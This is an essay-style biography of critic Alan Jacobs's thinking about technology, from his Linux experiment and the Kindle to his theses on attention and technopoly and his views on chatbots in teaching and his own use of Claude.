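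Jacobs then went back to the origin of the computer, in Alan Turing's paper "On Computable Numbers". (He dates it to 1938, but it appeared in 1936.) He admitted that he did not understand the mathematical problem Turing was trying to solve. He was interested in the machine Turing imagined along the way, which could imitate any other machine built on similar principles. By Jacobs's count, his laptop already did the work of a typewriter, a stereo, a mailbox, a chessboard, an encyclopedia and more than a dozen other things he had used separately in high school. He thought this ability to imitate set the computer apart from every other technology, because it gave people so few reasons to get up. The space they lived in shrank towards the size of the screen, and they used little of their bodies except eyes and fingers. They might also come to assume that anything they couldn't find on the computer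 wasn't worth looking for.

Jacobs had wanted Linux to be difficult because he believed that "the mind needs resistance in order to function properly". He was applying to thinking in general an idea from John Updike, who had written that much twentieth-century art seems to meet no resistance, while great novels "glow with the heat of resistance". Jacobs thought the mind learns about itself and its surroundings by running into limits. When everything on his Mac went smoothly, he couldn't tell whether the computer was yielding to him or he to it. With Linux, he had to go to the library and the bookshop and phone friends for help, and he believed it encouraged patience, humility and a willingness to be taught.

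Jacobs must have valued more than difficulty, however, since Word had been difficult too. He fought with Word until it wore him down and he gave in, but fighting with Linux taught him how something worked. Resistance in his sense has to be mutual, so a device that only frustrates its user doesn't provide it.

Jacobs conceded that he found the Linux experiment "hard to sustain" because he had a job to do and could not spend unlimited time on configuration files. OS X added to the difficulty by letting him type old-fashioned commands when he wanted to and return to the graphical interface when he got tired. He compared Linux to moving into a log cabin and OS X to visiting a dude ranch. Even so, after the experiment he used his Mac more self-consciously and found it easier to leave alone.

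Jacobs concluded that a computer is an extraordinarily adaptable tool that "lacks purposes of its own". Any purposes it seems to have belong to the people who made it, and he thought users should ask whether they share them. He took the standard to apply from Ellul, to whom he would devote the afterword of *The Year of Our Lord 1943* sixteen years later. Ellul used "technique" to mean the pursuit of the most efficient method in every part of life. He called for measuring it "by other criteria than those of technique itself" and described that task as a search for justice before God.

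This conclusion is a little too simple, given Jacobs's own evidence. In *Revenge of the Scroll* he had argued that numbering the Bible's verses led generations of Christians to treat it as a box of "bite-sized spiritual nuggets", which he called an unintended consequence. If so, a tool can change its users in ways nobody planned, and a person who asks only about the makers' purposes will miss those changes.

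### Blogs and lost concentration

Jacobs reprinted the series in his 2004 collection *Shaming the Devil*, then applied its ideas to blogs. At first he had hoped that blogs would let academics try out risky ideas away from the pressures of tenure. By 2006 he had given up that hope, and in *Goodbye, Blog*, also for Books & Culture, he called the blogosphere "the friend of information but the enemy of thought". He mainly blamed what Lessig would call the architecture of blogs. A blog puts the newest post at the top, and readers turn to it. A commenter who defends a point on Thursday and then leaves for work may not get back until Saturday, when everyone has moved on. Jacobs attributed the anger in these discussions to anonymity and human nature, and admitted that he had often sat with his hands frozen over the keyboard, trying to decide whether to treat an opponent as morally compromised or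 invincibly ignorant.

Jacobs went back to blogging. He contributed to a group blog, The American Scene, at the invitation of the conservative writer Ross Douthat, and in December 2008 he started his own, Text Patterns, about the technologies of reading, writing and research. In its first post he linked to "Goodbye, Blog" and said that he didn't repent of it. The web magazine Culture11 was the first host. Beliefnet's *The good news* welcomed the blog there, partly because Jacobs was so practical and had introduced the writer to two useful pieces of software. Text Patterns moved to The New Atlantis in February 2009. Its standing description, which appears above posts such as *too much of a good thing?* (2008), included the questions of what people lose and gain as these technologies change and "what's fun?"

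Jacobs also wrote longer essays for The New Atlantis. In *From Cursive to Cursor* he reviewed a history of writing tools by the linguist Dennis Baron, who had collected the protests against each new one. Jacobs complained that Baron never said whether the protesters were right. He thought readers assume they were wrong because they can't imagine living without the tools they have. He knew he would have published far less without a computer, but he wasn't sure the work would have been worse. He also criticized the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who had explained why he would not buy a computer while mentioning that his wife typed up his work on a typewriter. A reader pointed this out, and Jacobs called Berry's reply "frivolous". Near the end of the essay he quotes the same line from Ellul that he had used in 2002.

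By then his interest had become more personal. Towards the end of the decade he noticed that he was losing the ability to concentrate on a book for long, and he feared it might never return. When a reader of Text Patterns asked in February 2009 how he got anything done, Jacobs replied that he wasted a lot of time. He said that, as precautions, he checked Twitter once an hour, turned off email notifications and read only the web pages his news reader collected. In a passage that Pollock (2011) quoted in *Tune In, Opt Out*, he wrote that people tell themselves they need Twitter and Facebook when they "just like them very much". He thought liking them was reason enough to use them, provided that people remembered they were choosing.

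### The Pleasures of Reading

To his surprise, Jacobs soon regained his ability to read for long stretches by using a Kindle. He told John Wilson, the editor of Books & Culture, that he was in a bookshop with an armful of fat books in small print, including a novel by Stephenson, when he decided he did not want to carry them home. He put them back and bought a Kindle. When he read on paper, his hand would twitch towards a phone or laptop, and pressing the Kindle's next-page button gave it something to do. Before long, he was doing about half his reading on the Kindle.

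*The Pleasures of Reading in an Age of Distraction* (2011) turns this into an argument. The Kindle, Jacobs wrote in a passage that Doherty quotes in *Reading Is Fundamental (for Some)*, "generates an inertia" that makes it easier to go on reading than to do anything else. This fits his 2002 analysis rather well, though it sounds like the reverse of what he had wanted from Linux. A laptop imitates nearly every machine, but the Kindle of that time imitated little besides a book, so he could take it to the beach without bringing his work along. His evidence is his own experience, though, and he was a lifelong reader trying to recover a habit, which is easier than forming one.

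The book's main advice is to "read at whim". Wheaton graduates used to ask Jacobs for ten books that everyone should read, and he refused to name any. He said they had been reading what other people told them to since they were six, and that a sense of duty would not keep them reading for life. He hoped they would read some frivolous things. Auden thought that masterpieces were for the "high holidays of the spirit" and that nobody should always be in the mood for Dante.

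Jacobs banned laptops from his classes, partly because students played games on them, but more because he considered the book a technology too, one that many students had never learned to use well. He would have them keep a finger on page 36 while they turned to page 130, the kind of comparison he had found awkward on Voyager's electronic books.

Jacobs also argued that serious reading had always been a minority pursuit, in "We Can't Teach Students to Love Reading", published in The Chronicle of Higher Education in July 2011. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2012) reported that he had "scandalized the American academy". His view is less gloomy than it sounds, because if most people never read long books for pleasure, the internet cannot have stopped them.

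### The Atlantic

Madrigal hired him as a technology correspondent for The Atlantic in the year the book came out. When the magazine America asked why he had picked an English professor from a Christian college, Madrigal said that Jacobs was among the most interesting and heterodox thinkers on these subjects, took them more seriously than most people then did, and had analytical tools for social media that others lacked. He called Jacobs's Christianity "a bonus feature" that might help him notice unusual things. A feature from this period, which Observatório da Imprensa reprinted as *The Digital World Demands a New Mode of Reading*, presented Jacobs as either an inspiration or a rebuke to distracted readers, because he blogged and tweeted and still read more than ever.

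His Atlantic pieces were often about small features of devices. One from March 2012 concerned Amazon's free e-book samples, which contained the first ten per cent of a book. TeleRead reported his finding that some authors were already plotting their books to place a cliffhanger at the end of the sample. He also wondered what would happen if Amazon told authors where readers gave up, and suggested that if many stopped at the same point, the text might need more work (Benton, 2012). This was a modest example of what he had described ten years before, since a company had set a rule for its own convenience and novelists were starting to write to fit it.

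That July he wrote a mid-term report on electronic readers. In *E-Reading* (2012), he said that the novelty had largely worn off and few people still published laments for the smell of real books, so he could ask what had improved. According to a blogger's summary, *eReaders are great for casual readers, not so great for highlighting* (2012), he found that the devices were easier to read at night and had much better contrast, and that electronic ink still handled glare better than tablet screens. But he also found that they offered few typefaces, had poor letter spacing, and were bad for highlighting and note-taking. Easy note-taking was one of the few things he had liked about reading books on a laptop in 1998.

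## What has he argued about technology and AI since moving to Baylor?

Since moving to Baylor, Jacobs has written about technology mostly on his blog and for two journals, The New Atlantis and The Hedgehog Review. The Center for the Study of Technology and Society publishes The New Atlantis, whose editors say on the page *The Technological Condition* that they want a culture in which science and technology "work for, not on, human beings". Jacobs has written essays and blog posts for The Hedgehog Review, the journal of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, where he is a senior fellow.

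In his essays for the two journals, Jacobs criticizes what the critic Neil Postman called "technopoly", a culture that takes its goals and authority from technology. He asks whether anyone can still do anything about it.

### Attention and idols

In 2015 The Hedgehog Review's website published Jacobs's *79 theses on technology for disputation*, most of them a sentence or two long. A disputation was a formal debate in medieval universities, and the editors promised to argue with him over the following weeks. The New Atlantis printed a revised version, *Attending to Technology*, in its Winter 2016 issue, with his commentary on each thesis.

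The first thesis is "Everything begins with attention." People can't give the same attention to two things at once, so Jacobs thinks they should invest it at least as carefully as money. One way to save it is what the writer Matthew Crawford calls a jig, an arrangement that lets someone do a routine task without thinking. One of Jacobs's examples is making a large batch of muesli and keeping it in a plastic container. He would give the attention this frees to friendship and play. He scorns "mindfulness" as a cure for too much time online, because it calms the mind without addressing what the mind is attending to.

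He also thought that attention needs surroundings that people have to protect together, and that a habit of surveillance makes them harder to protect. He gave the example of a Maryland couple who were teaching their children, aged six and ten, to walk home from a mile away. Police picked the children up, and the parents faced neglect charges, which the authorities later dropped. Jacobs thought the state had come to treat watching children as the normal way to care for them, whereas these parents had been training theirs to be responsible.

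In the 2015 version of his theses, Jacobs called the internet a failed state. In the 2016 version he described it as an ecosystem of protocols, cables and routers rather than a state, and said it can work around damage to any one part. He argued that Facebook is a state of the kind Thomas Hobbes described, because users hand over their family pictures and conversations and trust it to keep them safe. Jacobs preferred an internet of small sites that people own themselves, alone or in groups, and compared it to the worker-owned cooperatives of Mondragon in the Basque country. He returned to this idea in "Tending the Digital Commons", a 2018 essay for The Hedgehog Review, arguing that people owe it to the future to leave the "walled gardens" of the big social media companies and look after the open web.

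Jacobs's theses about Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired and author of *What Technology Wants*, drew the sharpest reply. Jacobs answered that technology wants nothing, and that people attribute desires to their tools to avoid responsibility for what they do with them. He called this idolatry, and wrote that electronic technologies make good servants but "tragically incompetent gods". He saw the same mistake in a New York Times article about news stories written by algorithms, because the article never mentioned that people had written the algorithms.

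Ned O'Gorman disagreed in The Hedgehog Review's *79 theses on technology on things*. He described a film about the first test of a thermonuclear device, in which the narrator asks the chief engineer whether he can stop the firing mechanism. The engineer says he only has to push a button, but that doing so would waste a lot of work. O'Gorman argued that human decisions become built into the things people make, so an appeal to human agency does not solve the problem. He was willing to say that a button "wants to be pushed", though perhaps not in the way a person wants something.

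In the 2016 version, Jacobs replied that he could not see what it would mean to want something without having a will. He thought O'Gorman was really talking about affordances, the uses an object's design invites, and that people design these for their own purposes. This answers the point about the word "want" well but is weaker on the bomb, because the work already done was a reason to go ahead, whatever one calls it. Jacobs partly agreed with O'Gorman near the end of the essay, where he wrote that the idea of tools as neutral and obedient is also an illusion.

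He conceded more to his other respondents in a round-up for The New Atlantis. He agreed with Julia Ticona that the theses assumed a particular social position without specifying it. He also accepted a point most of the respondents had made, that he should separate individual choices from the economic forces that keep technopoly going. He wrote that boycotting Facebook or writing more by hand would not change technopoly, but might change him. He thought sending postcards to friends instead of tweeting at them was worth doing for that reason, as long as he did not mistake it for social criticism.

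### Why the critique has changed so little

In his next essays, Jacobs turned to the larger problem he had just set aside. In *After Technopoly*, Jacobs (2019) defined technopoly as the nearly inescapable rule of everyday life by those who make and deploy technology. He thought these rulers were good at analysis and control but profited from users who act on habit and feeling. He took the contrast partly from the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who distinguished a "technological core" of culture, concerned with manipulating things, from a "mythical core" that comes before any such reasoning. He borrowed the word "swarm" from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman to describe crowds that gather and scatter without fixed leaders. Outrage mobs on Twitter are one example, and Jacobs believed Silicon Valley did not care whom they attacked as long as they did so on Twitter.

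His main example was campus protest. Critics often tell students who shout down speakers that, to be consistent, they must accept being shouted down themselves. Jacobs thought this argument failed because it appeals to fair procedure, while the protesters had learned their convictions by living among people who shared them. His explanation is plausible for some protesters, but he offered no evidence about how students come to their views, and people who act from habit may also have reasons.

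Jacobs looked for a way out in Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy. One scientist, Sax Russell, wants to make Mars habitable by heavy engineering, and another, Ann Clayborne, wants to leave the planet as it is. A third, Hiroko Ai, starts a religion of the landscape, and enemies drive her and her followers into hiding. But living on Mars gradually changes the people who are trying to change it. Some settlers take up a slow, local kind of gardening, and Sax begins to wonder whether the engineering was only a first stage. The story gave Jacobs hope that a technological society might pass through its obsession with control and reach something better. He admitted that it was tempting to reply "Isn't it pretty to think so?" That reply has some force, because a novelist can choose how the settlers change. In the meantime, he recommended that dissenters keep out of sight, applauded nonviolent resistance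 without expecting it to win, and asked people to learn again how to make and receive myths.

Two years later Jacobs put the difficulty more bluntly in *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, published in The New Atlantis. He attributed a "Standard Critique of Technology" to Postman, Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann. They hold that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they are supposed to serve, and that the remedy is to choose tools that suit human life, such as a table where a family gathers or a musical instrument. Jacobs thought the critique was correct but had not even slowed technopoly.

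He gave two reasons for this failure. The critique appears mainly in books, which few people read. People are also "lazy herd animals" who choose whatever saves mental effort without cutting them off from their peers, and the critique offers no remedy for that. Meanwhile, smaller chips, lithium batteries and wireless networks had put the devices almost everywhere.

Jacobs took his own answer from the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that there is no single technology with a single future. Each culture can join its tools to its own understanding of the universe and of how to live, which Hui calls a "cosmotechnics". Jacobs illustrated the idea with a village in the *Tao Te Ching*, the classic Daoist text. The villagers have tools that would speed up their work a hundredfold, along with boats, carriages and weapons. They leave them all to gather dust rather than smashing them as the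 Luddites smashed machines. Jacobs also hoped for Daoist programmers. In a blog post, *Daoism and Cosmotechnics* (2021), he called the essay important to him personally but "peculiar", and explained that as a Christian he was drawing on Daoism as a philosophy, not a religion.

The villagers are an attractive example, but unlike the public Jacobs had just described, they are already content. If most people follow the crowd and avoid effort, they need a reason to start ignoring their phones. Jacobs thought sages might make this way of life compelling, but he left the question of how to form them for another time.

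### Powers greater than yours

In 2022 he tried Christian language instead, in "Something Happened By Us: A Demonology", also for The New Atlantis. The essay is probably the source of a passage he quoted in *where hope lies*, a blog post from late 2025. In that passage he asks readers to consider that when a tweet makes them angry or an Instagram post makes them envious, they are "dealing with powers greater than yours". He uses St. Paul's terms for these powers, such as principalities, and says nobody can overcome them by willpower. He says freedom begins with a proper demonology, and exorcism may come later. He asks readers only to consider the possibility, so it is hard to know how literally he means it.

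This differs greatly from the theses, in which he wrote that with imagination and determination "we can bend technologies to our will". Even in 2016 he was less sure of this than he sounded. In the same essay he compared his feelings about Twitter, and even his laptop, to those of Tolkien's Gollum, who hated the Ring but could not get rid of it.

By late 2025 he was describing technology in terms close to O'Gorman's. In *towards Old Man Willow*, he retold a story from the musician Brian Eno, who had asked Yamaha's engineers to make a synthesizer easier to program. They replied that nobody programmed it, because everyone used the preset sounds. Jacobs wrote that in a sense the synthesizer was using the people who relied on its presets. He thought social media and chatbots act on their users in the same way, and that resisting eventually becomes too exhausting.

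When a friend objected to the post, Jacobs added that he was criticising the makers of technology, not its users. Instagram, for example, could let people see posts in the order they appeared, but it makes this impossible. This is also the best reply to O'Gorman in Jacobs's work, since a design can constrain people without having desires of its own, and a company chose that design. But it also means that a determined user has less power than Jacobs promised in the theses. He advised people to stay away, and pointed out that he was not on any major social media platform.

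### Chatbots

In his posts about education, Jacobs prefers the word "chatbot" to "AI" because he thinks it is debatable whether large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are intelligent. In 2023 he expected students to have AI write their essays and universities to have AI comment on them, and he thought this might free everyone to get on with learning. About a year later, *automating bullshit jobs* discussed an estimate by Cameron Blevins, a teacher, that a custom chatbot could cut the time for grading an essay from fifteen or twenty minutes to two or three. Blevins worried that administrators would use the savings to hire fewer teachers. Jacobs agreed, and suspected that universities would "keep the bullshit and get rid of the humans".

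Jacobs rejected AI most firmly in *two summative thoughts about AI*, which he wrote between November 2023 and September 2024. He saw a struggle inside AI research between stewards, who felt a duty to look after a growing power, and exploiters, who wanted to use it to get rich. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Altman soon returned. Jacobs called the dismissal the stewards' last stand. He said he would have been cautiously hopeful if the stewards had kept some influence, but since they had lost, he felt he had to refuse AI "in any circumstances that I can control".

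He had made exceptions to this refusal by September 2024, when he asked Google's Gemini and ChatGPT to summarise Sayers's detective novel *The Nine Tailors*, as a student who had fallen behind might do. Gemini invented a murdered vicar and added Colonel Mustard, a character from the board game Clue. ChatGPT did better but put the wrong woman in a grave. Checking what students might be reading is a reasonable exception, but he also illustrated his post about the test with an AI-generated picture of Lord Peter Wimsey and Colonel Mustard. The two systems' mistakes are weak evidence about later ones.

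Most of his objections don't depend on such mistakes. In *AI Week!*, from the autumn of 2024, he complained that Baylor was holding an event likely to make people feel good about the AI companies. He accused the companies of trying to make everyone depend on them, of profiting from other people's words and images without any right to do so, and of using so much energy that it was sure to damage the environment. He thought a Christian university should at least ask them hard questions.

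In the spring of 2025, Jacobs wrote about language models in *the irrelevance of thinking*, a reply to the writer Mary Harrington, who had described AI as an extension of human thinking. He argued that the models simulate the products of thinking so that companies can sell them, and that their makers have little interest in thinking itself. He did not conclude that the models were evil or that selling them was wrong. His argument is stronger about the companies' motives than about the models, since a company that cares only about output might still build something that thinks. Jacobs later added a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that developers do not know precisely how their systems arrive at an answer. If so, the developers' intentions can't settle whether the models think.

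The distinction between product and process matters more in his teaching. The technology blogger John Gruber had argued that if a picture or song moves someone, learning which tools produced it should make no difference. Jacobs called this nonsense in *judgment day*, another post from 2025. He always goes to see a tiny carved Dutch altarpiece when he visits the British Museum, and said that his experience of it would rightly change if he learned it was 3D-printed. He also reads an essay differently if a twenty-year-old struggled over it than if the student had ChatGPT write it.

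He explained his classroom policy in *a word to my students*, also from 2025. He doubted that a student would follow a rule against chatbots when all their friends were using them and going out for tacos. Students who broke the rule would be lying about their abilities, he argued, and he would be vouching for skills they did not have. They would be found out later, perhaps in a job interview. He also disliked spending time trying to catch people. He concluded that he had to stop assigning work a chatbot could do, because otherwise he would be his students' "tempter".

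In practice, Jacobs hands out printed passages with very wide margins for students to annotate, and some of his colleagues in the Honors College have gone back to handwritten exams. He reported in autumn 2025 that almost all the students thought this was cool, because they knew it protected them from temptations they could not resist. They may well have meant it, but they were talking to the professor who had set the work.

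Jacobs is more hopeful about students than about adults. In *where hope lies*, he responded to an article in The Atlantic about professionals who had come to rely on chatbots, including one who took a month off, enjoyed thinking clearly and then went straight back to using them. Jacobs thought everybody already knew what they were doing to themselves, and that more articles would not help. He had been teaching *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Dostoevsky turns late from the ruined family to a group of boys whose characters are still forming. Jacobs said he did not give up on anyone, but his time was limited and he would spend it where it could do the most good.

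### Catastrophe, regulation and Claude

Jacobs has said little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a post called *normalizing*, from around the end of 2025, he recommended an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. He called this a helpful counterbalance to both utopianism and catastrophism, and complained that people in public debate treat everything as either the best or the worst thing ever, though he added that normal things can be very bad. He didn't estimate the danger or answer any particular argument for it, so the post shows a distrust of alarm more than a developed position on risk.

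In *two summative thoughts about AI*, Jacobs wrote that using the law against the exploiters was probably good, but that he could not see how such rich companies could lose in court or in the legislature. He did not say which laws he would want. He also quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that keeping control of AI does not require drastic policy, but did not say whether he agreed. In his blog posts on AI from 2023 to 2026, he takes no position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

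He has been freer with his opinion of people in the industry. In *faster*, a post from early 2026, he discussed Mikey Shulman, the head of the music-generating company Suno, who had described a songwriter in a creative lull as writing perhaps fifty songs a year. Jacobs pointed out that Bob Dylan had written about seven hundred in sixty-five years. The post is funny, but he also says that Shulman must be evil, sociopathic or self-deceived, which is hard to reconcile with the charity towards opponents he has recommended since 2001.

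By 2026 Jacobs was using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, several times a week. He described this in *against AI?*, a response to a campaign by the writer Paul Kingsnorth that asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work. He had asked Claude for recipes, a guide to the Chicago Cubs and the best way from Newark airport to Manhattan. He also dictated ideas into a voice recorder and told Claude to punctuate the transcript and remove repetitions without changing anything else. He thought this kept the spirit of Kingsnorth's pledge but not the letter, and wrote that he was okay with that.

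He did not mention his earlier refusal, explain why he had dropped it, or say whether his 2024 charges against the AI companies apply to Anthropic. Perhaps he just found Claude useful, as he had found Macs useful while complaining about Apple. He does not ask Claude to write for him, which is at least consistent with what he tells students.

Jacobs has also used AI for something closer to thinking. He gave Claude six years of his journals, 312,818 words, and asked which ideas had never led to anything. Claude reported that his most persistent subject was whether to keep using an iPad, and that the piece he had most often told himself to write was a theology of culture based on John Ruskin's *The Seven Lamps of Architecture*. Jacobs found this useful, but said he had not written the book because nobody else would be interested in it.
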